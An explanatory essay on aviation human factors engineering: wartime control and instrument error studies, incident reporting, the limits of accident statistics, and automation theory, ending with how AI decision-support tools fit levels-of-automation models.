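# Human factors engineering and the safety returns from human-automation interface design

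## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Human factors engineering, also called ergonomics, is the design of equipment, tasks and training to fit human abilities and limits. Its practitioners study how people see, remember, decide and make mistakes, and use what they learn to design dials, levers, alarms, written procedures and courses. The field is also used in medicine, power stations and software, but it developed furthest in aviation, where serious work on fitting controls to pilots began during the Second World War.

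In this field, an interface is the set of controls, displays and alerts through which a person and a machine interact and exchange information. *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training kit from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, defines automation as the use of machines to run a process without continuous input from an operator. An autopilot is automation, and its interface is the knob that sets it and the display that shows the setting.

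CASA also describes a disagreement over the greatest advance in aviation safety. Design engineers tend to name technology, such as the flight simulator or modern air traffic systems, while human factors experts tend to name the scientific understanding of human limits. The strong form of the experts' view is that better interfaces have saved more lives than better machines. If that is right, someone outside aviation who is building a decision-support tool, in which an AI system gives advice and a person decides, would have reason to work as hard on how the tool presents its advice as on how often the advice is correct.

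### Past gains and future gains

The boldest sentence in print on this subject comes from Graeber and Mumaw (2000), in *Realizing the Benefits of Cognitive Engineering in Commercial Aviation*, a chapter by two Boeing authors in the third volume of Harris's *Engineering Psychology and Cognitive Ergonomics* (2000). They grant that more reliable equipment will prevent some accidents, then call its potential contribution "negligible" beside that of more reliable human performance. Their main evidence is that investigators had named the flight crew as the primary cause of 70% of hull losses between 1988 and 1997. (A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.)

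This is a forecast; Graeber and Mumaw credit past safety gains to successive generations of aircraft. They want better procedures and training as well as better interface design, for air traffic controllers as well as pilots, and they do not present better interfaces as an alternative to better machines. Martins, in a later review of research on cockpit cognition, makes a similar but milder forecast that further safety gains will need better interfaces as well as better technology.

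The date matters too, because the accident rate appears to have fallen since the 1990s. *Future Flight Decks*, a NASA paper (Arbuckle, Abbott and colleagues, 1998), describes a hull loss rate that had barely moved in 20 years. With traffic growing, a flat rate meant more crashes. Graeber and Mumaw expected departures to rise from 17.8 million a year to 30 million in 2015. At about one serious accident per million departures, that would have meant one every week or two. They asked for the rate to be at least halved and perhaps cut fivefold. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists six hull losses in 33.1 million departures for 2025, or about 0.18 per million. One year is a small sample, but that is roughly the improvement they hoped for. These figures don't show what caused it.

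The popular claim concerns gains already made, and the 70% figure for human error is poor evidence for it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the jet accident rate fell over 50 years from about 5.0 to 0.35 per million departures, and that accidents from engineering failure dropped dramatically as aircraft became more reliable. On that account, human error stands out because machines fail less often, and its large share would reflect the safety gains that better machines had already produced.

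Arbuckle and colleagues report, however, that the mix of primary causes in 1987–1996 was much the same as over the whole period 1959–1995. If the crews' share held roughly steady while the total fell, then accidents blamed on crews must have fallen about as fast as the others, and reliable engines don't obviously explain that. Better interfaces might explain it, but so might simulators, better training, or aircraft that are easier to fly. The Flight Safety Foundation gives part of the credit to better communication between captains and copilots.

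The 70% figure is also incomplete. In the 1987–1996 data, investigators had established a cause for only 71% of the accidents. Of those, the flight crew was the primary cause in 71.7%, the airplane in 9.0% and maintenance in 6.2%. Arbuckle and colleagues add that investigators who settled on "pilot error" typically did not analyse why the pilot erred, although design and training nearly always contributed. The percentage therefore reflects how often investigators stopped at crew error, not how many crashes a better cockpit would have prevented.

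### What a cockpit contains

In early jets such as the Boeing 707, each cockpit dial generally showed one sensor's reading. The crew scanned the dials, combined the readings in their heads and had to notice for themselves when a value drifted out of range, because the warning system covered only the most critical failures. By the mid-1970s, the average airliner had more than 100 cockpit instruments and controls, according to CASA.

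An autopilot moves the aircraft's controls to hold a setting the crew has selected, such as a heading or an altitude. Each type of setting is a mode. Early jets had simple autopilots with one or a few modes for each axis of motion.

Around 1980 manufacturers began to replace separate dials with electronic screens, hence the name "glass cockpit". In the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, the crew could type their route into a flight management system (FMS), a computer that guides the autopilot along it. They could see the planned track on a map display instead of working out their position from several instruments. These aircraft also had more complicated autopilots, partly because the FMS added its own modes. Their central alerting system ranked alerts strictly: a "warning" required immediate action, a "caution" required immediate awareness and later action, and an "advisory" required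 awareness and possibly action. Later flight decks, including those of the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 747-400, put all the primary flight information on a few screens.

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Older aircraft use cables and hydraulics to carry the pilot's movements to those surfaces. Engineers can program the fly-by-wire computers with flight envelope protection, which stops pilot inputs from taking the aircraft beyond safe limits of speed, angle or load. This protection entered airline service with the A320 in 1988.

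### Four kinds of change

To compare interfaces with machines, one has to decide which improvements belong to which.

| Kind of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine reliability | How rarely engines, structure and systems fail, whoever is flying | An engine that fails less often |
| Interface | The controls, displays and alerts | The map display linked to the FMS |
| Automatic protection | What the machine does by itself, or prevents the operator from doing | Flight envelope protection |
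| Crew training and procedures | What crews learn, and the steps they follow | The take-off checklist |

The crash of Boeing's prototype Model 299 bomber on 30 October 1935 illustrates these distinctions. The aircraft climbed steeply after take-off, stalled and hit the ground, and both pilots died. Investigators found no mechanical malfunction; the crew had forgotten to release the gust lock, which held the control surfaces fixed. Boeing responded with a procedure, the pilot's checklist, and CASA credits checklists with making ever more complex aircraft manageable. Boeing could instead have changed the interface, for example by adding a light that stays on while the lock is engaged, or added automatic protection, such as a lock that releases itself at take-off power. More reliable engines would not have prevented the crash. In the MD-11 freighter accident at Louisville in November 2025, by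 contrast, the left engine separated from the wing just after the aircraft rotated for take-off, which no cockpit display could have prevented.

This division is for convenience, and some equipment fits more than one category. The Boeing 777's electronic checklist is both a procedure and an interface, because it senses the position of switches and ticks off items by itself. Other sources divide the subject differently. *Intervention Strategies*, a NASA report on managing cockpit error, separates traditional human factors engineering from better feedback and from displays that make a wrong input obvious. The National Academies sort human factors by design, operations and maintenance.

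Automatic protection is the hardest feature to classify, because engineers and human factors specialists can both claim it. If software prevents a pilot from stalling an aircraft, an engineer can fairly call the aircraft a better machine, since the software works whether or not the pilot understands it, and a human factors specialist can just as fairly call it design for human limits, since the software contains human mistakes. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) does not separate the two, and counts electronic displays, terrain warnings and envelope protection all as "technology". It credits that technology, along with training, regulation and safety culture, for accident rates about three times lower in the fly-by-wire generation than in the one before it.

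That classification is reasonable for a manufacturer, but it makes the claim about interfaces untestable. Any reduction in loss-of-control accidents that envelope protection brought could be credited to either the machine or human factors engineering, depending on how envelope protection is classified. Putting it in its own category at least keeps the disagreement visible. Terrain warnings are easier to classify. A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and alerts the crew, who must still pull up, so it falls under interfaces, although the database and computing behind the alert are machinery by any definition.

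### Measuring something rare

Safety is usually measured by fatal accidents and hull losses per million flights. The two often differ, and only 24 of the 81 hull losses Boeing counts for 2016–2025 involved deaths. Airbus points out that the threshold of economic repair falls as an aircraft loses value, so damage that an airline would repair on a new jet can make an old one a hull loss. Comparisons between old and new types therefore somewhat favour the new ones.

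The strong claim is about lives, but neither measure counts them, and a fatal accident may kill one person or several hundred. The counts also depend on who compiles them. For 2025, the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, while Airbus reports three in 35.2 million. Both manufacturers' statistics omit the year's deadliest crash, a Boeing 787 accident in June that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause.

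Analysts also sort accidents by type, and two types come up often. Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is a collision with ground, water or an obstacle without any sign that the crew had lost control. Loss of control in flight (LOC-I) covers accidents in which the crew lost control in the air, unless a system failure was mainly responsible. These labels don't explain why an accident happened, a shortcoming that Arbuckle and colleagues criticize in accident statistics generally. A crew may fly into a hill because of a misleading display, a wrong clearance or fatigue, and all three cases would be classified as CFIT.

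The deeper problem is that fatal accidents are rare. Suppose a new display halved the risk of a fatal accident and half the world's flights had it. A standard statistical test would need about 49 accidents in the flights without the display and about 25 in the others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a baseline of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights, Airbus's figure for 2025, that many accidents would take roughly 1.1 billion flights, or some 30 years of world jet traffic at the present level. Boeing counts only 998 million departures since 1959. Most design changes reduce risk by less than half, and no airline fleet stays unchanged for 30 years.

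Researchers mostly measure substitutes instead of accidents, such as how often pilots misread an instrument, how quickly they react to an alert, and whether they notice a mode change. These substitutes are plentiful and experimenters can control them, but it is hard to infer from them how many accidents a design prevents. A display that halves reaction time does not necessarily halve crashes, and it may not reduce them at all if the crew already had time to spare.

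Each kind of evidence has a different gap. Pilots' accounts of their own mistakes can reveal which controls people confuse, but usually not how often. Laboratory and simulator experiments are the best way to establish cause, because the experimenter can change one display and leave the rest alone, but they rely on the substitute measures just described. Studies of crew training have the same limitation and rely heavily on attitudes and observed behaviour. An accident investigator can reconstruct in detail how one crew misunderstood its automation, but has no records of the thousands of safe flights with the same design. Comparisons of accidents before and after a warning system was introduced use real crashes, but training, airports and air traffic control changed in the same years. Fleet statistics cover nearly every flight but are the weakest guide to cause, because a new generation of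 aircraft brings new engines, screens and software all at once. Experiments on people who take advice from AI systems are closer to the simulator work, because the experimenter knows which advice was wrong and can count how many people followed it.

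## What pilots reported about confusing controls and dials

During the Second World War, investigators in the US Army Air Forces wrote "pilot error" in more and more accident reports. Most military psychologists worked on selecting and training aviators, so the natural response was to pick better pilots or train them harder. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) wrote with some impatience that psychologists had usually accepted whatever the engineers built and then helped people adapt to it. A research group at Cambridge had begun to study equipment design in 1939, and by the end of the war some American psychologists had also concluded that the cockpit's design was causing many of the mistakes.

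### Chapanis and the shaped knobs

In 1943 the Air Forces asked Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, why crews of B-17 and B-25 bombers and P-47 fighters so often retracted the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. (Flaps are wing panels that add lift at low speed.) According to Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, Chapanis immediately saw the likely cause. The two controls were side by side, and in most cases they were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. In the C-47 transport the controls were further apart and worked in different ways, and C-47 copilots never made the mistake. This suggested that the cockpit's design was causing the errors, since there is no obvious reason why C-47 crews would have been more careful.

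Chapanis's remedy was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the landing-gear control and a wedge on the end of the flap control, so pilots could tell them apart by touch. Engineers call this shape coding. Manufacturers worldwide adopted the two shapes after the war, and US certification rules for airliners still require them.

The story usually ends with the accidents stopping. *Pilot Error, Chapanis and The Shape of Things to Come*, Hall's article for software designers, says they fell to zero overnight but gives no source. Walsh's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* is a little more careful, saying the confusion was "virtually eliminated". The claim goes back at least to Roscoe, who wrote that crews of the modified planes stopped retracting their wheels after landing. He was writing 54 years after the event and, by his own account, relied largely on his recollections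 and correspondence with colleagues. None of the three says how many of these accidents happened before or after the change, or how many aircraft were modified. The Association for Psychological Science's biographical article *Alphonse Chapanis* describes the identical switches but does not say that the crashes ended.

Hall mentions that later B-17s also had a spring-loaded cover over the gear switch and a metal channel around the flap switch. If these guards and the knobs arrived at about the same time, we could not credit a fall in accidents to the knobs alone. The list of aircraft is also open to some doubt. In *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, a thread on a hobbyists' forum, one contributor says that the P-47's gear lever ended in a large ball and its flap lever in a small cylinder, though he concedes that this may have been a later model.

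The Air Forces' own psychologists began collecting pilots' accounts of errors late in 1945, about two years after Chapanis's investigation, and the errors still included confusion between flaps and landing gear. This is the best evidence that shape-coded knobs did not end the confusion immediately. Some accounts may describe earlier events, or aircraft that never received the new knobs, so they do not show that shape coding failed. Shape coding was cheap and probably helped, but nobody who repeats the story offers a measurement of how much.

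### 460 errors with controls

In August 1945 the Air Forces set up a Psychology Branch at Wright Field under Paul Fitts. He and Captain Richard Jones collected 460 accounts of errors in operating aircraft controls, through interviews and written reports, and published their analysis in July 1947. They proposed that a great many accidents resulted directly from how equipment was designed and where it was placed in the cockpit. This departed from the customary assumption, described in a passage Walsh quotes, that engineers should prevent accidents due to faulty equipment, while those in charge of selection, training and operations should prevent accidents due to pilots.

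They sorted the accounts into six types:

| Type of control error | What the pilot did | Share of 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Operated the wrong control | 50% |
| Adjustment | Moved a control too far, too little or too slowly | 18% |
| Forgetting | Failed to operate a control at the right time | 18% |
| Reversal | Moved a control in the wrong direction | 6% |
| Unintentional activation | Operated a control without realizing it | 5% |
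| Unable to reach | Could not get to a control when it was needed | 3% |

In a typical substitution error, a pilot confused the flap and landing gear handles, or the throttle, propeller and fuel mixture levers. The order of those three levers varied between aircraft. It was throttle, propeller, mixture in the B-25; propeller, throttle, mixture in the C-47; and mixture, throttle, propeller in the C-82. A pilot who had thoroughly learned one order would reach for the wrong lever in another aircraft, especially when he had no time to look.

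Fitts and Jones recommended standard positions for controls, simpler layouts, and an arrangement that followed the sequence of use. They also wanted interlocks, which block an action when conditions are wrong for it, such as retracting the wheels while the aircraft is standing on them. An interlock is automatic protection in the terms used earlier, so even this founding study went beyond interfaces. They concluded that practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, sometimes made errors with controls, and that better design could substantially reduce both the errors and the accidents. The interviews support the claim about pilots' errors well, but the claim about better design was a reasonable prediction that they had not tested.

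### 270 errors with instruments

Fitts and Jones (1947) published the companion study in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* that October. They asked each pilot to describe an error he had made, or had watched someone else make, in reading an instrument, detecting a signal or understanding instructions. They interviewed fifty pilots individually, recording them on magnetic wire, and fifty more in groups of five to ten. They also distributed a printed form to serving pilots and to former pilots at universities. Of the 524 forms returned, only 187 described an instrument error. All accounts were anonymous, and the researchers accepted only detailed, factual ones from the pilot who made the error or an eyewitness.

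| Type of instrument error | Share of 270 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several pointers, or a pointer and a numbered window | 18% | Reading the altimeter wrong by 1,000 feet |
| Reversal | 17% | Taking a dive for a climb |
| Misunderstood signals | 14% | Treating a reach for a control as an order to raise the wheels |
| Poor legibility | 14% | Missing a wrong setting because the marks were dirty |
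| Substitution | 13% | Reading engine speed as manifold pressure |
| Trusting a failed instrument | 9% | Steering by a gyro that had tumbled |
| Misread scale | 6% | Flying 210° instead of 21° because the card omits the last zero |
| Bodily illusion | 5% | Feeling a roll during level flight in cloud |
| Forgetting to check | 4% | Not setting the gyro compass to match the magnetic one |

The altimeter caused more trouble than any other instrument. It had to cover about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet on a dial under three inches across. It used three pointers, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet, which the pilot had to combine in his head. Thirty-six pilots described an error of exactly 1,000 feet. Most who misread the altimeter thought they were higher than they were, which is the dangerous direction. One B-29 pilot practising night landings flew his circuit 1,000 feet too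 low, hit an open field short of the runway, bounced, and stayed in the air long enough to land with a ruined nose wheel.

Fitts and Jones listed possible altimeter designs, including separate dials, a moving tape and a pointer combined with a counter, but did not claim to know which was best. A colleague, Walter Grether, was already comparing designs in timed tests.

Pilots also made reversal errors, in which they read an instrument backwards. The bar on an artificial horizon stays level with the real horizon while the aircraft tilts around it, so it appears to tilt right when the aircraft banks left. The designers assumed that pilots would read the bar like the view through the windscreen, but one C-47 pilot who glanced back at the instrument during a steep bank turned the wrong way and rolled to almost 90 degrees. A B-24 pilot taking off before dawn read a dive as a climb, pushed the nose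 down further, and realized his error only when he heard the air whistling past the cabin.

Grether proposed that a pilot who can see outside treats the real horizon as fixed and his aircraft as moving. In cloud, he treats the cockpit as fixed, so he reads the small moving bar as his own aircraft. Fitts and Jones added that the panel was inconsistent. If a pilot on an instrument approach drifted right of course, the needle showing his rate of turn moved right, while the needle showing his position relative to the runway's radio beam moved left. Experiments at the same laboratory suggested that either convention worked about equally well when all the instruments used it, but that pilots made many more errors when they had to switch between the two.

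They hypothesized that instruments read together should all follow one rule and that the moving part should move the way the aircraft does, and they proposed testing both ideas. Western aircraft have nevertheless mostly kept the moving horizon bar. The accounts were useful for identifying this problem, but they did not establish which remedy to choose.

Many of the other errors took less theory to explain. One B-25 pilot, who had recently been flying B-26s, reached up during take-off for a trim control that was in the ceiling of a B-26. His copilot mistook the movement for the signal to raise the wheels and raised them. The left engine coughed at about the same moment, the pilot cut the power, and the aircraft slid along the runway on its belly. In a training flight with one engine deliberately throttled back, a student had to work out which engine was "dead" from one dial with needles marked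 1 and 2 and another with needles marked L and R. He began to shut down the good engine, but his instructor stopped him. During a Japanese air raid, another pilot jumped into a newly delivered fighter, found the instruments rearranged, and drove it around the airfield instead of taking off.

Fitts and Jones made ten specific suggestions. They wanted a uniform arrangement of instruments, distinctive dials for engine speed and manifold pressure, a separate dial for each engine, and a warning flag on any instrument that had stopped working. They also wanted spoken commands or mechanical signals to largely replace hand signals. Four suggestions concerned lighting, dirt, frost and slow-glowing markings. The last was a mechanical checklist that would make it impossible to skip an item. Decades later, the Boeing 777's self-ticking checklist used a similar idea. Fitts and Jones admitted that only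 a few of the 270 errors had an obvious fix in equipment design, and that problems with instruments were harder to solve than problems with controls.

### How much a remembered error can show

The accounts show that particular confusions happened, and to many different people. Thirty-six pilots reported the same 1,000-foot mistake, which is hard to explain by individual carelessness. The 270 errors involved 34 types of aircraft. The person at fault was acting as first pilot in 125 cases and was an aviation cadet in 48, so inexperience cannot account for most of the errors either.

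The percentages in the tables are shares of the errors that pilots remembered and chose to describe, so they do not show how often pilots made a given error per flight or per reading. Fewer pilots described instrument errors than control errors. This might mean that they made fewer, but Fitts and Jones also suggested that misreadings often went unnoticed or were harder to remember. A pilot who misreads his altitude by 1,000 feet in clear air may never find out, whereas he would know if he had landed with the wheels up. Pilots who died because of a misreading could not report it, although an eyewitness sometimes could.

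Pilots reported 140 errors in daylight and 80 at night. Since most flying took place by day, Fitts and Jones inferred that the error rate was higher at night. That is plausible, but they had no record of the hours flown in each condition. For the same reason, they could not use the interviews to measure the effect of a fix. They would have needed the number of errors per flight with the old design and with the new one, in otherwise similar flying.

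In 1949 Fitts classed the two studies under the "critical-incident technique", meaning the collection of detailed accounts of specific errors or difficulties. He described such surveys as ways of identifying and defining problems, in contrast to carefully controlled experiments. He also made a separate argument for working on the human side, anticipating Graeber and Mumaw's forecast by half a century. If the errors of a system's parts are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the machine contributes a typical error of 10 and the person one of 50, the total is √(10² + 50²), or about 51. Perfecting the machine would reduce the total only to 50, an improvement of 2%.

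The arithmetic is right, but the numbers are invented, and the argument also works in reverse if the machine is the weaker part. The arithmetic also describes scatter, such as how far a navigator's position estimates fall from the true position. Engine fires and misread altimeters don't combine that way. They cause crashes separately, so eliminating either one prevents all the crashes that it alone would have caused.

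The error categories have held up reasonably well. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (Flach, Larish and Weinstein, 1989) adapted the original questions for pilots, drivers and computer users. The categories for control errors carried over better than those for instruments, and the control errors of drivers and computer users looked very similar. This suggests that people in general tend to operate the wrong control and that design can make the error more or less likely, though it doesn't show how much difference any one design makes.

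### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The wartime interviews were a single survey, but in the 1970s US aviation set up a permanent service to collect pilots' reports, after an accident that such a report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington Dulles, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew thought their approach clearance allowed them to descend immediately. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

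The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the reports in 1976. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which also accepts reports from controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

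Fitts and Jones had promised anonymity, whereas the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) offers confidentiality. Reporters give their name and telephone number on a detachable strip so that an analyst can call to ask what happened. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter, and removes identifying details before adding the report to a public database. FAA rules forbid the FAA to use these reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

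The immunity is limited. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar data, it can still investigate and put the violation on the pilot's record. It will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no accident or crime, and did not reveal a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no finding of a violation in the previous five years, and must be able to prove, with the returned strip, that he or she sent the report within ten days.

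The interface problems in the reports changed as cockpits changed. Crews described typing a wrong waypoint into the flight management system, setting a wrong altitude, or finding that the autopilot had not levelled off where they expected. The last problem is often mode confusion, a mismatch between what the operator thinks the automation is set to do and what it is doing, which does not clearly fit any of the 1947 categories. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that crews have continued to select wrong switches and misread instruments since the 1940s, and now also confuse automation modes. The aviation news outlet AIN (2026) discusses a recent case in which a Boeing 777 crew inadvertently rejected a take-off, although the airline had already reviewed its procedures for moving critical flight controls.

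Voluntary reporting skews which errors get recorded. The waiver gives pilots most reason to write when they have broken a rule and somebody else may have noticed, so a missed altitude that a controller saw on radar is more likely to reach NASA than confusion over a display that nobody else noticed. Pilots also seem to leave out errors that they corrected quickly. Incident reports contain relatively few slips, in which someone intends the right action but carries out the wrong one, apparently because crews usually catch them before anything worth reporting happens. Yet half of the control errors that Fitts and Jones collected were substitutions, many of them slips. The wartime researchers asked for any error, whereas ASRS receives the ones that people consider worth reporting, so we can't conclude from the difference that shape coding and standard layouts had solved the problem.

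NASA warns users of its incident report database that the counts are at best a minimum. A hundred reports of a confusing display mean that it confused crews about a hundred times or more. If the number of reports doubles the next year, the display may have become more common, or pilots may have read about the problem and started to report it.

A survey with a fixed period gets a little closer to an error rate, because investigators know how many pilots they asked and the period covered. In November 2003, Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, wrote to 5,000 commercial pilots for its *Aviation Safety Survey* and asked for the most serious error each had made or seen in the previous year. But pilots still decide whether to reply, and a question about the most serious error misses the small, frequent ones that a better switch or dial might prevent.

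## Theory of how automation changes the operator's task

The pilots whom Fitts and Jones interviewed flew mostly by hand. Once machines could steer, navigate and monitor for faults, designers had to decide which tasks to leave to people, and psychologists began to argue about what those tasks would be like.

### Dividing the work

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board paid ten psychologists to plan research for a future air traffic control system. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, considered four possible systems, ranging from full automation to human controllers with better displays and computers. To help the board choose, they listed what people and machines each did better.

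| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Sensing faint signals, such as a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night | Responding quickly and with force |
| Recognizing patterns, such as their own car in any light | Repetitive work, with fewer errors and no boredom |
| Improvising when something new happened | Computing, and deducing results from given rules |
| Judgement, which draws on long-term memory | Holding information briefly and then erasing it |
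| Reasoning from evidence to a new principle | Doing several things at once |

Humans were much slower than machines. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments. Fitts and colleagues admitted that they could not foresee what engineers would build later, and parts of their list of human strengths are now out of date, most obviously pattern recognition.

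The list's main weakness, which updating would not fix, is that it compares a person and a machine on one task at a time. If an autopilot takes over the steering, the pilot has the new task of watching it and gets less practice at steering. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, agreed with earlier critics that such lists ignore how the person and the computer work together, and how the person is to stay skilled and motivated. Thomas Gordon, who reviewed the 1951 report before publication, had already warned against treating people as machines, because what they do depends on much more than the information they receive. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes this further, arguing that human factors engineers tend to use training, procedures and automation to control the variability of human performance, but that few of those remedies would work if people did not vary what they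 do.

In the 1951 report that contained the list, Fitts and colleagues also warned that people become inattentive when they watch equipment that rarely requires them to act. They pointed out that a controller cannot make sensible decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic up to that moment. They wanted human jobs to be active and interesting, and suggested that machines should generally monitor people instead of the reverse. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that issued the report, was not convinced. He wrote in his foreword that readers might question whether people were such poor monitors, and that experiments could settle it.

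### Too much automation?

By 1980, engineers could automate many of the cockpit functions that pilots had performed by hand. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, argued that the question was now whether engineers should do so, and that cockpits might already be too automated.

They objected most to the idea that automation removes human error. In March 1979 a twin-propeller Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles with an autofeather system. When an engine loses power, this system turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow, so that the crew won't shut down the wrong engine in a hurry. A hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the system feathered the right propeller even though that engine had not lost power. This led the crew to make the error the system was meant to prevent. They shut down the left engine, and the aircraft ditched in the Pacific with loss of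 life.

Wiener and Curry also found that automation created new ways to make mistakes. One crew entered a northern latitude into the navigation computer instead of a southern one, noticed only after take-off, and had to fly back because they could not reset the system in the air. Investigators had not yet cited lost flying skill as a cause of an accident, but instructors were noticing it. One training manager described good copilots who had become inactive or complacent after eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When they moved back to the Boeing 707 to train as captains, the airline had to double their en-route training time.

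Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous kind. Crews expect very unreliable equipment to fail, and they become good at coping when it does. Very reliable equipment seldom fails. Equipment in between can seem dependable for so long that the crew is unprepared when it fails.

They also distinguished between automating control, as an autopilot does while the pilot monitors, and automating monitoring, as a warning system does while the pilot flies. A designer can automate either without the other. Too little automation of control tires pilots, and too much can leave them bored, complacent and out of practice.

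These cases show that automation can contribute to accidents, but not that there was too much of it. To show that, Wiener and Curry would have needed to know how many crashes the same devices had prevented. They credited one such device, the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), a predecessor of TAWS, with a dramatic fall in terrain accidents despite its frequent false alarms. The later accident record doesn't show that there was too much automation either, since the hull loss rate eventually fell while cockpits became steadily more automated. If the extra automation did harm overall, other improvements outweighed it.

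Wiener and Curry wanted automation to proceed with more care, not to halt. Writing alone some years later, Wiener argued that people should return to a more active role, with help from decision-support systems, instead of serving mainly as monitors of automatic devices.

### What is left for the operator

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical manufacturing, with some examples from aviation. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These typically include watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

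Taking over from an automated system requires physical skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Something has probably also gone wrong when manual control is needed, so the operator has to be more skilled than usual.

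Operators' knowledge of the process fades too. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to respond quickly to a failure has no time to do this.

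Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they mean.

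The irony that matters most for decision-support tools is that a person must approve the decisions of a computer installed because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator cannot check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve them.

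She proposed that automatic systems should fail obviously. Wiener and Curry describe a Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged so unobtrusively over the Atlantic that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. She also suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If they must check a computer's individual decisions, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Plants that rarely need manual intervention may therefore have to spend the most on operator training.

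Bainbridge also had doubts about computers giving operators advice. People who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly than people who work out the actions for themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through.

Bainbridge showed that the operator's remaining job is hard, but not that automation causes more accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manual control leads to 10 accidents per million hours, and that operators of an automatic system must take over 10 times in the same number of hours to prevent an accident. Even if they are out of practice and fail four times, accidents drop from 10 to 4. Her remedies would still be worthwhile, since better-prepared operators might fail only once or twice. The early experiments she cited had mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when they had a single variable to control, but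 better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### Where an AI recommendation fits

Designers can also automate part of a job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, treated which part to automate and how far to automate it as separate questions. Their model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic.

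For decisions, they used a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person gets no help. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts on its own and the person has less and less say or information, until at level 10 the computer ignores the person.

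The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), for example, warns of nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend. It automates most of the first three stages, but the pilot usually flies the manoeuvre.

An AI recommendation has a similar place in the model. In what Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call "AI-assisted full human control", the AI system gathers and combines information and may also select an action, but only the person acts. Their example is GridOptions, a tool in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans for preventing overloaded lines, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. That puts it at about level 3 for decisions, while a tool that recommended a single plan would be at level 4.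 For an AI adviser of this general kind, the work might divide as follows:

| Stage | The AI system | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Collects measurements and forecasts | Notices if something is missing |
| Analyse it | Predicts which lines will overload | Judges whether the prediction is plausible |
| Select an action | Recommends one plan or a few | Accepts, changes or rejects the advice |
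| Carry it out | Does nothing | Carries out the chosen plan |

A person can have full authority over the action and still depend on the AI system for nearly everything they know about the situation. This is one reason to be wary of the phrase "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase reassures people without describing what the human does. They would rather know whether the advice comes before or after the person forms a view, and whether the system waits for an instruction or acts unless somebody stops it.

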